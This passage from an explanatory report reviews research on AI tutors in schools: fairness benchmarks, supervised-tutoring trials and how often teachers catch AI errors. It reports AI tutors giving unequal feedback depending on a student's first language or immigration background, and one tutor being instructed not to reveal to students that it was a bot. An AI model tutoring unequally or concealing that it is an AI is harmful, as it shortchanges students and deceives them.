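*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in whole conversations. Five AI tutors, including GPT-5-mini, worked through maths, physics and chemistry questions with a student played by another model. Each tutor received one fact about the student's gender, immigration background, first language or family income. The simulated student did not receive this fact, so its instructions stayed the same. An AI judge then scored how well the tutor identified mistakes, withheld answers, broke problems into steps, suggested what to do next and kept a suitable tone.

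Zhao and colleagues measure each gap on a scale from 0, where neither group comes out ahead, to 1, where one group always does, and treat 0.10 as the smallest gap that matters in practice. The largest gaps appeared in physics. First language produced a gap of 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini, and immigration background produced a gap of 0.22 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Gender and income generally mattered less.

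Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained for tutoring. The tutoring version had a larger first-language gap in all three subjects. In maths, the gap was 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the original model.

These averages don't account for direction, so they don't show which group received better tutoring, and random variation alone will push them somewhat above zero. Real students also make different mistakes from simulated ones and ask for help differently. The study gives a school good reason to test its tutor for unequal treatment, but it can't show how much that treatment would harm a real class.

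### Why reading messages one at a time isn't enough

If the prompt mentions that a student is learning English, an AI tutor might write "Remember to capitalize 'I'" instead of commenting on the student's argument. A teacher who reviews the comment has no reason to change it, because it is a good comment and the teacher never sees what the tutor would have written otherwise.

Reading the whole class's feedback doesn't show a teacher whether an AI tutor is biased, because the students wrote different essays. If English learners receive more comments on grammar, they may have made more grammatical mistakes. A teacher may also share the tutor's bias. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially White teachers, tend to overpraise minority students and hold back criticism. A teacher with that habit could easily approve feedback that praises a student but doesn't help them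 improve.

A paired comparison avoids this problem by keeping the work the same and changing only the description of the student, so differences in essay quality can't explain differences in the feedback. The comparison needs many pairs because a language model may word its feedback differently each time it receives the same prompt. Over hundreds of pairs, this random variation tends to cancel out, while a consistent difference between groups remains. Du and colleagues checked for this variation by submitting 300 unaltered essays twice, and found at most tiny differences beyond what chance would produce. A vendor or school district can run such a comparison before any student uses the tutor.

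### When educators preferred the AI tutor

Human tutors make mistakes too, and AI tutoring can compare well with human tutoring. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues showed 35 people with teaching experience pairs of conversations about maths word problems, one with a human tutor and one with an AI tutor. They did not tell the participants that AI was involved. Five people judged each of the 210 pairs on empathy, conciseness, engagement and scaffolding, which means helping students reach an answer without giving it to them.

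The AI tutor did better than the human tutors on all four, although its lead on engagement could have been due to chance. Its advantage was largest for empathy, where 80% of the judges chose the AI more often than the human. The AI was also better at holding back answers. In 45 of the conversations it never told the student the answer, while in the matching conversations the human tutors sent 40 messages that gave something away.

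The preferences were modest, though. Adding up the five judges' votes for a pair gives a score between −5 (all prefer the human) and +5 (all prefer the AI). The average score for empathy was only +0.65, and judges often disagreed about the same pair.

The study also used MWPTutor, an AI tutor with more safeguards than usual. It constrains GPT-4 with fixed rules designed to keep its feedback correct, and Pal Chowdhury and colleagues chose it because an unrestricted model might give students wrong information. The result is therefore weak evidence about tutors that vendors build from a single prompt. The judges saw only the first five turns of each conversation, and the recruitment website did not verify their teaching experience.

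The text-only format put the human tutors at a disadvantage. They could only type, while a classroom teacher can use tone of voice and facial expression and can notice that a student has stopped writing. Their spelling mistakes may also have counted against them. They knew that the "student" was an AI program, so they had little reason to be encouraging. Because every student in the study was simulated, the comparison could not measure whether anyone learned more from the AI tutor.

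## Do students learn more when a human supervises the AI tutor?

The main trials published so far don't show whether checking an AI tutor's messages helps students learn, because none compared two groups that used the same tutor, with messages checked for only one group. In the Google and Eedi trial, students who chatted with a supervised AI did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. In two other trials, students using an AI reading tutor had a helper beside them. The helpers got students to use the tutor more, but reading scores did not improve.

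### How the Google and Eedi trial worked

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports on seven weeks of lessons in May and June 2025 at five UK secondary schools. The 165 students were 13 to 15 years old and used Eedi for an hour of maths a week. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

The researchers first randomly assigned 91 students to written hints and 74 to tutoring. Whenever one of those 74 students got the first question in a unit wrong, an on-call tutor opened a chat, and the platform chose at random whether the tutor would write the messages or supervise LearnLM. A student could have a human tutor for one mistake and LearnLM for the next. Because the same students had both kinds of session, a difference in ability between groups can't easily explain the results. But the design can't show how several months with only one kind of tutor would affect learning.

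Students couldn't easily tell which kind of session they were in, because the screen looked the same and the model was instructed not to let them know it was a bot. They had agreed beforehand to take part in a trial in which their tutors might use AI support.

### What the supervising tutors changed

Tutors sent 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) exactly as written and changed the other 926. The trial's headline approval figure is 76.4% because it also includes drafts in which a tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

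Pacing was the main reason for 44.3% of the changes. LearnLM's drafts tended to include further questions after a student had reached the right answer, and all five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this problem. In one case, a student had chosen the correct option and the draft included a question about why it was correct. The tutor replaced the question with the explanation.

Another 33.6% of the changes made a message clearer or more accurate. For example, a tutor replaced LearnLM's question about what "subtracting 0 from 20" meant in the context of a graph with one about how many students were in the class. A further 19.5% adjusted the tone. Tutors removed emojis that one tutor thought came across as fake. They also liked to greet students they had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because its prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions.

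Nearly two thirds of the changes concerned how hard to push students or how to speak to them, rather than whether the message was correct.

### Why 0.1% is a minimum error rate

The trial reports five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. One was the misquoted "Certain". In the others, LearnLM gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, asked about three numbers when there were two, gave a probability as 0.3 instead of 0.5, and put the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence.

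The paper describes an audit of every draft, but the researchers looked for these errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. They merely counted the drafts that tutors approved unchanged, so the five errors don't include any false statement that a tutor approved there without noticing.

The 0.1% figure thus divides the errors found in 926 drafts by a total of 3,617. If one in a hundred of the approved drafts also contained an error, that would add 27 errors and bring the rate to about 0.9%. Nothing in the trial suggests that the rate was this high, and LearnLM's prompt included the correct working, which should have kept errors rare. But the published audit can't rule it out. Independent experts could check by re-reading a random sample of the approved drafts. If they read 300 and found no errors, the error rate among approved drafts would very probably be below 1%.

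The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Correcting the highest common factor took only a one-character edit, so the 76.4% figure counts that draft as approved.

### What students learned in the trial

After each hint or chat, the student tried the same question again. A student who got it wrong a second time had two attempts at a similar question before moving on to the next unit, which covered a new topic. The researchers adjusted the success rates below for how well each student had done before the trial.

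| Help after a mistake | Correct on the retry | Correct on any later question in the unit | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor alone | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Students did far better on the retry after either kind of tutoring than after hints, but this is weak evidence of learning because the chat had just covered the same question. The first question of the next unit is a better test because students have to answer it without help.

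On that question, supervised LearnLM was 5.5 percentage points ahead of human tutors working alone, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The data are compatible with a large advantage for LearnLM, no difference, or a small advantage for the human tutors. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better.

The trial was too small to measure a 5.5-point difference reliably. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1,200 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that large. This comparison had 328 sessions with LearnLM and 376 with human tutors. Students also answered the question on the same day as the tutoring, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered a week later.

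The headline of an Eedi press release says that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support. An Eedi newsletter fits the evidence better, calling the trial "a small first study" and saying that it is not definitive proof.

One explanation for LearnLM's lead, from an episode of the Mr Barton Maths Podcast with Eedi's chief impact officer, is that LearnLM kept asking questions, while human tutors who were short of time tended to cut students' thinking short. If this is right, supervision could have done some harm, because the tutors' most common edit was to end LearnLM's questioning sooner. But those edits may also have helped, because students who lose patience and stop replying don't learn from further questions.

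In the trial, LearnLM drafted messages for an expert teacher. No group used it without a supervisor, so the trial can't show which effect was larger or what the teacher added to the AI. The SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, from the Stanford programme that includes NSSA, goes too far in suggesting that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own".

### Trials in which AI assists a human

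Strong evidence on AI tutoring is still scarce. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 800 papers and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, including the Eedi trial. None of the 20 tested an AI tool that students used in American schools. The SCALE Initiative's November 2026 update, published under the same title, raised the total to 52. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools. Many studies of AI tutors don't measure learning. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues examined, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured a result for the learner or the task.

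One of the largest trials tested Tutor CoPilot, which gives a human tutor more freedom than Eedi's system did. The tutor chats with the student and can click a button to see three replies suggested by the AI. The tutor can send or edit one, ask for others, or ignore them all. The student never interacts with the AI directly.

In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 783 tutors access to the tool of the same name for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The tutors taught maths online to 1,013 students at nine American schools, according to *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The pass rate on a short quiz at the end of each session was 66% for students whose tutors had access to the tool and 62% for students whose tutors did not.

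Access to the tool raised the pass rate from 56% to 65% among students whose tutors had low quality ratings, and the benefit was smaller for students of higher-rated tutors. Tutors with access asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often, while tutors without it gave more generic encouragement such as "That's a good try!"

Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool in a session raised the pass rate by 14 points. Giving tutors access to it raised the rate by only 4 points, so they must have used it in only about three sessions out of ten. A quiz on the day's topic overstates lasting progress. Over a full year, Wang and colleagues' rough estimate is a gain of 0.024 standard deviations on a standardised maths test, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

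The results for weaker tutors matter for oversight because a tutor who benefits from the AI's suggestions because of inexperience may also be less able to recognise a bad one. Some tutors told the researchers they had to simplify replies that were "too smart" for the student's grade, so those tutors were exercising some judgment. The main results don't include a count of the bad suggestions tutors rejected or passed on to students.

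FeedbackWriter suggests comments on essays, and teaching assistants decide whether to adopt or edit them. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants on a large undergraduate course. Students who received these comments revised their essays better than students who received comments written without AI. The researchers attribute this partly to detailed marking criteria that the instructors had refined over several rounds. They say the criteria made the AI's suggestions more accurate and easier for assistants to check. Students who revise better with these comments may not write a better essay next time without them.

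NSSA concludes that current research supports using AI to help human tutors, not to replace them. That is a fair reading of which approach has the better record. But the trials of Tutor CoPilot and FeedbackWriter, like Eedi's, compared a human who had AI help with one who did not, so they are evidence that AI can improve a human's teaching but can't show whether an AI tutor teaches worse when nobody checks it.

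### AI tutors whose messages nobody checks

The best-known warning about unsupervised AI comes from a high-school maths trial that Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. About 1,000 students practised either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI.

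The trial also included a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) reports that this version removed the harm, but students learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes. Changing the software was therefore enough to prevent the harm, without an adult reading the chats.

Khanmigo, which also withholds answers, has had the longest test. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. Students who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions in small groups. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in most schools, practice software without an AI tutor. The main analysis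 covers 6,902 results, each from one student in one term.

Students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations more in maths over a school year, and about 0.08 in the second year. For students who took part throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, calls 0.14 the number to "anchor on" in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. It is a reasonable estimate of the whole programme's effect on regular participants, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Khanmigo. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found similar gains for each hour of practice.

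Students rarely had real conversations with the tutor. In the second year, 96% of them sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median student sent none on two thirds of the days they practised. The median student contacted it in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. If students rarely discuss maths with the tutor, correcting its replies can't raise their scores much.

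A teacher or specialist led each group of students, and the teacher could follow their progress on a dashboard. The trial therefore tested an AI tutor whose messages nobody approved, but with an adult in the room who was responsible for the session.

AI tutors can teach well without human supervision under some conditions. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors, human tutors on live video calls and no tutoring, using questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Students made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors. Both kinds of tutor knew which questions the student had missed on a first test, and neither saw the final test. The result is strong evidence that an AI tutor can be useful without a human in every conversation, although preparing someone for an admissions test is very different from teaching a 12-year-old a remedial lesson.

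Results at universities have varied. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a trial at the University of Maryland that randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. The assistant reduced students' engagement and grades. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial that encouraged instructors to design their own AI tools for their courses. This raised results on supervised, in-person exams among 7,200 students. Course activity records showed no change in engagement, so the students apparently didn't learn more by working more. The instructors may have helped by deciding what the AI was for, which is different from reading its messages.

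### Correcting the AI or keeping students working

A supervising adult could improve learning by correcting the AI or by keeping the student working. Eedi's tutors did both when they replaced a wrong number and when they let a bored student move on before the student gave up.

Correcting factual errors could have had only a small effect on the Eedi results. The tutors supervised 467 of the sessions in the main analysis, and the audit found five errors. Even if each error had occurred in a different session and would have led the student to answer the next question wrong, catching all five would have raised the average success rate by only about one percentage point. A trial would need roughly 36,000 sessions in each group to detect a difference that small.

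Supervision would help more with a worse tutor. A supervisor who stopped an unrestricted chatbot from giving away answers would prevent the kind of harm that Bastani and colleagues found. Average scores can also hide rare but serious failures. A school might reasonably want someone to catch one dangerous message in ten thousand, even though doing so would never show up in maths results.

*Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a trial of supervision itself. It reports two randomised trials of whether an adult or older student could keep elementary students working with an AI reading tutor, with 174 students in one school district and 181 in another. All the students had the same software and scheduled time to use it, but some worked independently and others worked in small groups with a human helper. The helpers were after-school staff in one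 district and middle school students in the other. They checked in with the children, encouraged them and fixed technical problems, but their duties did not include teaching reading or reviewing the AI's output.

Students without a helper barely used the software. Around 40% in the first district and 47% in the second never used it, and average use was about 2 and 5 minutes a week. Helpers increased use by roughly 1 minute a week in the first district and 4.4 in the second, even though part of each session was spent on conversation. Students with a helper also read 71% more stories in the first district and 80% more in the second, but their reading scores did not improve.

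Keeping students working may still be useful. The software's provider says benefits usually begin at around 30 minutes a week, but students averaged far less than that even with helpers. In the first district, a helper added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole trial.

Adults had a much larger effect in a programme in India that combined protected practice time, supervised use in class and coordination with teachers. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026), in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, found that the programme raised students' use of Khan Academy from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week. Maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks. The researchers credit the way schools organised the practice, not the technology or the content. The measures they describe did not include checking an AI tutor's replies.

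A study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, also fits this explanation. Teachers in an Arizona school district chose which problems to assign, and about half of the 6,000 students solved at least two a week. Barshay reports that those students scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used Goblins less or not at all. The study was not randomised, so the students who practised more may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

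Software may be able to do some of this work. Asher and colleagues built a tutor that started a conversation after every answer, so a student who made a mistake didn't have to ask for help. They tested it online with 400 adults who were learning to write equations for problems about fences. The tutor guided people to correct 64% of their errors. On test questions similar to the practice problems, its users scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read an explanation of the answer. Their sessions took nearly twice as long, but they found them less frustrating.

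Those participants were paid adults in a session of about 20 minutes, and getting a class of teenagers to reply is harder. During the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo to open automatically, but students did not message it more often. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat better results from building AI help into exercises that students had to master before moving on. But the gains on a later test were only marginally significant and came mostly from material students had already practised.

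A school that wants better maths results may therefore gain more from an adult who walks around the room than from one who reads the chats. But an adult who only walks around will miss errors that students don't notice.

### A trial that could measure the effect of supervision

Researchers could separate the effect of approving the AI tutor's messages from the effect of keeping students working by giving every student the same tutor and varying what the adults do. One group would have an adult who approved messages, a second would have an adult who kept students working, a third would have both kinds of supervision, and a fourth would have neither. Comparing the third group with the second would show what approving messages adds when an adult is already keeping students working.

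Eedi's second trial can't show how much of an AI tutor's benefit comes from the supervisor, because a human reviews every message in both of its AI groups. Eedi's *Launched* describes a twelve-week study, begun in spring 2026, of 1,525 students at ten UK secondary schools. It has four groups: ready-made practice and videos, a human tutor, an AI tutor that knows about the current mistake, and an AI tutor that also knows the student's history. According to the registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student stays in one group throughout and takes an independent maths test at the beginning and end. The trial can therefore show whether the benefits of supervised AI last longer than a day.

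A larger trial is under way in the 2026–27 school year. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes plans to test Eedi in about 236 classes with around 5,900 students, and to measure whether it helps students from low-income families in particular. Its stated aim is to measure the effect of Eedi as a whole, not of human review.

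## Do teachers catch the AI's mistakes or simply approve them?

In experiments, teachers and tutors left many of an AI's mistakes uncorrected, even when the information they needed was on the screen. In real courses, reviewers approve most AI drafts unchanged, but the published logs don't record how many of those drafts were wrong. There is good evidence that reviewers can miss errors, but much less about how often they do in ordinary classrooms.

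### What an approval rate leaves out

An AI tutor's approval rate rises when reviewers miss its mistakes, so a vendor that advertised this rate would look best with the least careful reviewer. If the tutor drafts 1,000 messages and 50 are wrong, a reviewer who catches all 50 and changes nothing else approves 95% of the drafts. A reviewer who catches only 20 approves 98%, and 30 wrong messages reach students. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading anything approves 100%.

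In this example, the approval rates of a perfect reviewer and a reviewer who approves everything differ by only five percentage points, and the difference shrinks as the AI improves. If 5 messages in 1,000 are wrong, the perfect reviewer approves 99.5%. Edits made for reasons other than errors can easily hide such a small difference. Most edits in the Eedi trial concerned pacing and tone, so we can infer almost nothing from the 74.4% approval rate about the errors the tutors missed.

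Two experiments avoided this problem because the researchers knew which outputs were wrong. One involved teachers in Greece and the other tutors in the United States.

### Wrong grades from an AI and from a colleague

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to grade one piece of student work each, usually in their own subject. The work had five parts, and a checklist showed which were correct. Each teacher also saw a suggested score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one correct part, which deserved a 2, so the suggested score was always either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that the score came from a colleague, and told the others that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

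The researchers then measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3 points.

| Suggested score | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Difference after adjustment (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 where 8 was fair | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (+0.10 to +0.50) |
| 5 where 2 was fair | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to +0.41) |

When a harsh score carried the AI label, the gap between teachers' grades and the fair grade was 22% larger, after adjusting for teachers' subject, county and background. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both percentages describe distance from the fair grade, not the share of teachers who corrected the score.

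An error of a third of a point out of ten is small on one exercise. But if an AI grader were often too harsh, the errors would add up over a term instead of cancelling out, and some students would fall just below a pass mark.

Even when teachers had a checklist and the suggested score was labelled as a colleague's, their grades were 1.4 points from the fair grade when the suggestion was harsh and 1.9 points when it was lenient. Much of the error therefore has nothing to do with AI. The experiment can't show how much of it came from seeing a suggested score, because every teacher saw one.

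For lenient scores, Goulas and colleagues detected no difference between the labels, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. Still, in a combined analysis, the AI label widened the gap significantly more for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

### Why a harsh AI might seem competent

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers take harshness as a sign of competence. After grading, the teachers rated whoever had suggested the score on ability, responsibility, fairness, intent and how well they understood the reasoning. The researchers estimated that perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh scores, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Teachers did not see leniency as a sign of competence in an AI, and their low opinion of the lenient AI apparently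 made them more willing to correct its score.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. Teachers gave the ratings after the grade, so one who had kept the 5 might have rated the grader highly to justify that choice. The paper's results are also hard to reconcile. The explanation requires the AI label to raise perceived ability when the score is harsh, but the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations, with a smaller difference for harsh scores.

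On average, the teachers were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5) and leaned towards seeing it as ethically unacceptable (−1.3), though nearly half used AI at least once a week to prepare lessons. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Schools may therefore not be able to rely on sceptical staff to catch errors. However, each teacher saw only one label (AI or colleague), so the experiment couldn't compare how much the same teacher deferred to each.

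The effect on harsh scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Megalokonomou calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, because these teachers often lead the adoption of AI in schools. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, and the paper advises caution about the differences.

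A single exercise in a seven-minute online survey is also very different from marking a class's work. No real student's grade was at stake, which may have made teachers less careful. But an essay doesn't come with a checklist of what is right and wrong, and a tired teacher with thirty essays might rely on the AI more. Every suggested score was wrong, so the experiment couldn't test whether teachers would accept correct ones.

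The same researchers have registered a follow-up that would address some of these limits. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025) would have about 1,500 teachers grade several pieces of work with no AI suggestion, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and a short reason for it. Some of the AI grades would be wrong. The registration lists no results.

### Tutors who overruled a better AI

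In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise was effective. Effective praise had to be sincere and specific and credit the student's effort rather than talent, so a bare "good job" would fail.

Each participant judged 20 pieces of praise without AI and 20 with each of four versions of AI help. One version showed only the AI's verdict, and the others added a written explanation, highlighted phrases or both. GPT-4 produced the verdicts, and the researchers chose the examples so that 16 of every 20 verdicts were right. They also made sure the first five were right so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in the AI. This may have encouraged over-reliance later.

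When the AI was wrong, the tutors were also wrong in 66% of cases if they saw only its verdict and 75% if they also saw a written explanation. Without any AI, they were wrong on 52% of the same kind of cases, so many of these cases were difficult for them anyway. The AI's wrong advice raised their error rate by 14 percentage points without an explanation and 23 with one.

Across all participants, the written explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, with no significant effect on overall accuracy. Highlighting had no detectable effect on agreement in either case.

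The table applies the paper's error rates to 100 judgments to show how the two kinds of mistake combine. Its rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Who decides | Right among the 80 the AI got right | Right among the 20 the AI got wrong | Total right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Tutors alone | 59.9 | 9.7 | 69.6 |
| Tutors who see the AI's verdict | 63.5 | 6.8 | 70.3 |
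| Tutors who also see a written explanation | 67.5 | 5.0 | 72.6 |
| Non-tutors who see both | 70.8 | 4.1 | 74.8 |

Tutors who saw only the AI's verdict corrected about 7 of its 20 errors, but they also got about 16 of the other 80 judgments wrong by not following its correct advice, which made them less accurate overall than the AI alone. Chen and colleagues found that the AI alone was more accurate for every version of its advice, whether the people using it were tutors or not.

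Across all the versions, the non-tutors did slightly better than the tutors because they followed the AI more often. The two groups did about equally well without AI, so the tutors' training had given them no measurable advantage on this task, and the result doesn't show that expertise is a handicap. The tutors apparently trusted their own judgment more without being more accurate. Their average age was 22, and an experienced teacher might have done better.

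The correct answers in this experiment were also partly a matter of opinion. Two senior tutors labelled the praise and a learning scientist settled their disagreements, so some of the participants' "errors" may have been reasonable judgements. A maths teacher checking whether the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 3 should be right far more than 70% of the time.

### When review makes the result worse

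Review reduces errors only if the teacher corrects bad drafts more often than they spoil good ones. Teachers can spoil a good draft because they don't always recognise it as good.

Let *a* be the share of outputs that the AI gets right, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its good outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review helps if

(1 − *a*) × *d* > *a* × *s*.

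When an AI is right 80% of the time, tutors reviewing its judgments improve on its accuracy only if the share of its errors they correct is more than four times the share of its correct judgments they get wrong. The tutors who saw only the AI's verdict went wrong on about 21% of its correct judgments. They corrected 34% of its errors, but would have needed to correct more than 82% to improve on the AI.

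As the AI improves, teachers have fewer errors to catch, so they must spoil fewer good drafts for their review to help overall. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain errors, a teacher who catches 20 of them but spoils 20 of the 950 good drafts, or about 2%, provides no net benefit.

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but classroom errors vary in seriousness. A student loses very little when a teacher replaces a good question with a slightly duller one, but may be spared weeks of confusion when a teacher stops a message that would have taught a false rule. A reviewer who makes many unnecessary changes can therefore still be worth having, provided those changes do little harm and the errors caught are serious.

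Reviewers may also help more when they know something the AI doesn't. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Teachers have contextual information too. One of the Greek teachers asked whether an AI could know that a student had been absent because of illness. A teacher who considers this when reviewing an AI's grade adds information that rereading the essay would not provide.

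### Automation bias outside education

Some of the most striking evidence of automation bias comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

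Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether a tissue sample was above or below a 25% threshold for tumour cells, and then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these, the AI corrected their mistake, and in the other 38 it led them to abandon a correct judgment.

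Those 38 cases are about 7% of all 560 assessments, which include some where the AI was right and others where the expert was already wrong. The remaining 93% is therefore not the rate at which experts resisted bad advice. The mammogram figures cover only cases with a wrong suggestion, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

People can wrongly overrule an AI and wrongly defer to it on the same task. In a fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A teacher could therefore overrule an AI tutor when it is right and barely check its work when it is confidently wrong.

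Whether teachers correct a mistake also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. If approving a draft takes one click and correcting it takes a paragraph of typing, a teacher has a reason to approve even a draft that seems slightly wrong.

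### What reviewers do in real courses

Logs from real courses record what reviewers changed, but usually not which outputs were wrong. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* covers 117 teachers who approved AI-drafted comments on the Tutoria platform. They sent 1,050 of the 1,349 drafts (77.8%) unchanged. Nearly half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the most active tenth revised about two thirds of theirs.

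Teachers who never edited a draft may have been rubber-stamping, but there are other explanations. Teachers reviewed about 12 drafts each on average, but the number varied widely, so some of those who never made an edit may have seen only a few. They also marked the student's answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the AI wrote its comment, so even a teacher who skimmed the comment had already made the most important judgment. According to the paper, acceptance may reflect time pressure or the effort of editing rather than agreement. The paper does not report how many of the 1,050 unchanged drafts contained errors.

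When teachers edited, they mostly shortened the comment, from an average of 48 words to 41. A few edits reversed the AI's assessment. One teacher replaced a message that began "Congratulations!" with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another added a warning about possible plagiarism.

The teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial assessed each essay on many separate criteria. According to *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, they kept 88.7% of the AI's judgments and reversed the other 2,747 (11.3%). On first drafts, they reversed 4.7 judgments per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second. The researchers attribute the drop to the second assignment's clearer marking criteria. That is plausible, but the log would look the same if the assistants had started checking less.

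The assistants said they found it harder to notice when the AI was too lenient than when it was too strict. If the AI marks a criterion as missing, the assistant has a reason to look for it in the essay, but if the AI marks it as met, the assistant may move on. The teachers in the Greek experiment also ended up further from the fair grade when the suggested score was lenient. The AI label made a difference there only for harsh scores, but this need not contradict what the assistants said, because the teachers had a checklist and didn't need to search for the errors.

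Some reviewers edit the AI's work before approving it. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026) gave 11 teaching assistants at Princeton University optional AI drafts of feedback after the assistants had graded an answer. The assistants used the drafts in 54% of cases and usually adapted them. The overlap in wording between the draft and the final comment averaged 0.60, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 3.9% of submissions, the assistants said the draft had made them think their own grade was too high, so the drafts also helped them notice their own mistakes.

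Graduate assistants at Princeton rated the drafts less useful than undergraduate assistants did, yet used them about twice as often (82% versus 41%) and changed the wording less. As in Greece, people relied on the AI despite their low opinion of it. But the graduate assistants had already decided on a grade, so the drafts might simply have saved them some typing.

*PyEvalAI* (2025) reports that human tutors on a university numerical mathematics course checked AI grades for 277 solutions and changed the score in about a third of cases. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who were asked to oversee an AI grader began by grading every test themselves and comparing the results. A teacher who did this all year would save no work. Checking was the purpose of both exercises, so the participants had more reason to be careful than a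 busy teacher would.

Most of this evidence comes from universities. The Tutoria data include high school chemistry classes in Brazil, but the paper combines them with data from university teaching and controlled studies, and it reports edits but not reading times. It is reasonable to suspect that schoolteachers approve AI output without reading it, but these studies don't measure how often this happens or how many errors reach students as a result.

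### A glance and a click

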